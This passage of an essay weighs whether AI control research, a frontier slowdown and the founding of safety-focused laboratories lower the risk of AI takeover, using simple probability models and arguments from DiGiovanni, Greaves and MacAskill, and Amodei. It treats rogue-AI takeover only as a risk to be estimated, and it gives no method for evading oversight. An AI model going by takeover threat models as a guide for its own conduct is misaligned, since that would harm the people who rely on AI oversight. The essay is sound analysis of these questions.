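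If benevolent control is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives two more pairs of cases like this, and the break-even points below follow from his figures.

| What differs within the pair | Better case | Worse case | Work is beneficial if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of benevolent control | 2, total +0.0058 | 0.2, total −0.0122 | The value is above 1.42 |
| Change in the chance of a rogue AI | −0.5 points, total +0.0005 | +0.5 points, total −0.0045 | The chance falls by more than 0.4 points |
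| Rise in the chance of benevolent control | 0.2 points, total +0.0010 | 0.04 points, total −0.0003 | The rise is above 0.075 points |

The first pair concerns whether the goal is good, and the second whether the work achieves it. In both cases of the third pair, the work lowers the chance of a rogue AI by 0.2 points. But in the worse case, most of that probability goes to "anything else", which in this pair is even worse than a rogue AI. So someone can be right that control work prevents takeovers but wrong that it improves the future.

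It seems reasonable to require that a future run by benevolent people never be worth less than one run by a rogue AI. This would rule out the worse case in the first pair, but the other two pairs already meet the requirement, and the total still changes sign in them. The assumed changes in probability also look far too large for one research programme, but this doesn't affect the sign, because making every change a thousand times smaller would just make the total a thousand times smaller.

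The more serious weakness is that DiGiovanni doesn't show that every combination of values within his ranges is reasonable. An expert might have good evidence that control work rarely speeds up capabilities, or that the developers who use it remain careful, which would rule out some of the harmful cases. The model shows what a defender of control work has to establish, but the argument depends on ranges that are guesses.

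### The defence of work against existential risk

Greaves and MacAskill reject ranges as wide as DiGiovanni's. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they say that no reasonable representor contains a probability function on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation, or one life per $100,000, counting future lives. If functions that imply such a small benefit are unreasonable, functions that imply harm presumably are too.

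If they could support their position, it would defeat the objection from imprecision. According to critics, they discuss some ways safety work could backfire but don't show, for each intervention they recommend, that the benefits outweigh these harms. In the takeover example, they would have to show that a rise of more than 2 points is unreasonable. The size of the future doesn't help them show this, because it magnifies harmful side effects as well as benefits.

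Other defenders set a lower standard, comparing safety work with making no preparations. By that standard, spending an afternoon thinking about what happens if a programmer reverses a plus or minus sign seems bound to do some good. OpenAI researchers once made this mistake while training a version of the language model GPT-2. The argument is convincing for this kind of work, since it is hard to see how checking for sign errors would start an arms race, but less so for publishing a general method that makes every company's systems more capable. Even checking for sign errors could have a large side effect if it made a risky system reliable enough to release.

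Charbel Raphael, who co-founded the training programme ML4Good, argues that defenders of work against extinction can treat the probability of extinction as a specific problem and look for actions that plausibly reduce it, as people do with any tractable problem. On this view, they don't need to estimate every effect until the end of time.

This describes well how people organise such work. But a health official who aims to reduce malaria can count cases afterwards, whereas nobody can count extinctions to tell whether the probability of extinction has fallen. The official also has independent reasons to think that less malaria is good. An impartial altruist who is unsure whether the future will be good can't assume that survival is good.

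DiGiovanni names Carl Shulman, Joe Carlsmith and Matthew Adelstein as defenders of the view that mainstream work on existential risk still comes out ahead after accounting for even the most far-fetched considerations. He thinks they need to spell out their case much more carefully. Shulman also rejects the objection's framework. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying that replacing precise credences with coarser ones "leads to worse decisions and predictions". This claim has the same limit as Lewis's, since the forecasting record covers only questions that someone eventually answers.

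In a comment on DiGiovanni's summary, Elias Schmied takes a more modest approach to one proposed intervention, promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism. This could lead to commitment races, in which rivals hurry to bind themselves to a position before the other side does, but Schmied has considered that risk and doubts that it outweighs the obvious benefits. Weighing particular harms like this is probably the best way to defend an intervention, because it gives critics something definite to dispute. But it leaves out harms that nobody has thought of, so it can't satisfy someone who accepts DiGiovanni's premises.

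### Whether slowing frontier development helps

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In a September 2026 essay, he called for the industry to pace its progress, with coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. Supporters of a slowdown hope that safety research will catch up. Opponents fear that companies and countries that slow down will lose their lead to less cautious ones, and that everyone will wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

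Whether a slowdown reduces the risk of AI takeover depends partly on how much it erodes careful developers' lead. Suppose careful developers have an 80 per cent chance of being first to build a system capable of taking over, and the risk of takeover is 10 per cent if they are first and 20 per cent if less careful developers are. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 per cent. A slowdown gives the careful developers time to reduce their risk to 7 per cent, but it may make them less likely to be first.

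| Chance that careful developers are still first | Overall risk after a slowdown |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6% |
| 62% | About 12% |
| 50% | 13.5% |

A slowdown that every developer joins lowers the risk without changing the lead. A slowdown that only the careful developers join raises the risk if their chance of being first falls below about 62 per cent. If the others also adopt the new safety methods and reduce their risk from 20 to 17 per cent, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a slowdown because they have different expectations about how rivals will respond.

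Amodei's emphasis on coordination makes sense on this model, but it is an argument for a coordinated slowdown and doesn't show that one will happen. The opponents' argument assumes that others will press ahead, so it doesn't show that slowing down is harmful in general. Anthropic and its competitors have commercial interests in which rules everyone follows, which is a reason to check their claims about coordination and slowing down.

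Within a few years, observers could check whether companies kept to an agreement, whether others narrowed the gap, and whether the extra time produced safety methods that developers used. If the results are good on all three, a government can reasonably claim that the slowdown gained useful time without losing the lead. It still can't claim to have lowered the risk of AI takeover, because that depends on how well those methods work on systems that don't exist yet. The overall effect will take even longer to judge, because a slowdown may change which countries dominate the next century and how much power their governments have.

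If someone's credence that a pause would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, maximality favours neither pausing nor continuing, even though most of that range is above one half. Even a precise credence of 0.6 might not be high enough to favour a pause. If a pause that backfired did twice as much harm as a successful one did good, her credence would have to be above two-thirds to favour pausing.

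### Whether safety work sped up the race

The other dispute is partly about the effects of founding new AI laboratories. Worries about dangerous AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and former OpenAI employees who wanted a stronger focus on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Supporters hoped that careful people at the frontier could study the most capable systems and set an example for others. Critics reply that the new laboratories brought in money and talented researchers and gave existing companies more rivals to race against.

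Nielsen argues that safety research itself may also hasten dangerous capabilities. A method for making a system follow instructions can improve safety and also be what allows a company to sell the system. Whether the method shortened the time to dangerous capabilities depends on how soon someone would have developed it anyway for commercial reasons. The same problem arises with Haber's synthesis of ammonia, because other chemists were working towards it too.

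It is similarly unclear whether public warnings help. DiGiovanni lists early efforts to raise awareness of existential risk from AI among actions that presumably once seemed robustly good. One critic guesses instead that most people involved already thought the effect could be good or bad. If so, this is a poor example of opinion changing, but it also means that most of the campaigners acted without being confident they were helping.

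The figures from the slowdown model also apply to founding a careful laboratory. The risk of takeover is 10 percentage points lower when careful developers are first, so a laboratory that raises the chance of this from 60 to 80 per cent lowers the risk by 2 points. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 point, the laboratory does more good than harm provided it brings dangerous systems forward by less than two years. Someone who thinks it brought them forward by six months will calculate a net gain of 1.5 points, while an estimate of three years gives a net loss of 1 point.

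Both sides can find evidence for parts of this calculation. Researchers can trace whether and how quickly methods published as safety work ended up in commercial products, and whether rival companies copied a laboratory's precautions. They can also compare the laboratory's early promises with what it did once competition intensified. But nobody can observe the world in which its founders stayed out of the race, so estimates of how much time was lost will remain rough.

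The founder of an AI laboratory can claim that other companies adopted a particular safeguard because of her laboratory, if records support this. She can't claim that the laboratory made a catastrophe less likely just because none has happened. Similarly, a critic can cite faster releases as evidence that the laboratory intensified competition, but they don't show that the world would have been safer without the laboratory.

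### What people doing this work can say for it

Some people work on AI safety mainly to protect those alive today. Their claim that the work helps is easier to defend than an impartial altruist's, because it doesn't depend on whether the distant future is good or what aliens might do with the galaxy. They still have to consider complacency, faster AI progress and less cautious rivals, since all of these could hurt people alive today. But evidence about those effects can arrive soon enough to change what they do.

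An impartial altruist might instead justify continuing her safety work with a wager. If nobody can tell whether the work does more good than harm, she loses nothing by continuing, and if somebody can, the work may be very valuable. This wager supports continuing only if she already has some reason to think that her current work would turn out to be the best option. In the first case, DiGiovanni points out that cluelessness about total consequences doesn't undermine values such as honesty and compassion, and these might favour spending her time on something else. In the second case, the best available estimate might favour a different kind of safety work or none at all.

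DiGiovanni also asks people to be clear about their reasons for acting. One researcher may believe she has weighed all the consequences and found that her work is good in expectation. Another may have no idea whether hers is, but continue because nobody has offered her anything better. They may do the same work for years, but he expects the second to be more open-minded if a better option comes along.

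He suggests a way to make progress on the forecasts that both researchers need. People could test forecasting methods both in fields where new discoveries have often overturned earlier conclusions and in fields where they rarely have, and see which methods stay accurate as such surprises become more common. A method that failed badly where surprises were common would be a poor guide to the effects of AI safety work, and one that did well there would deserve more trust.
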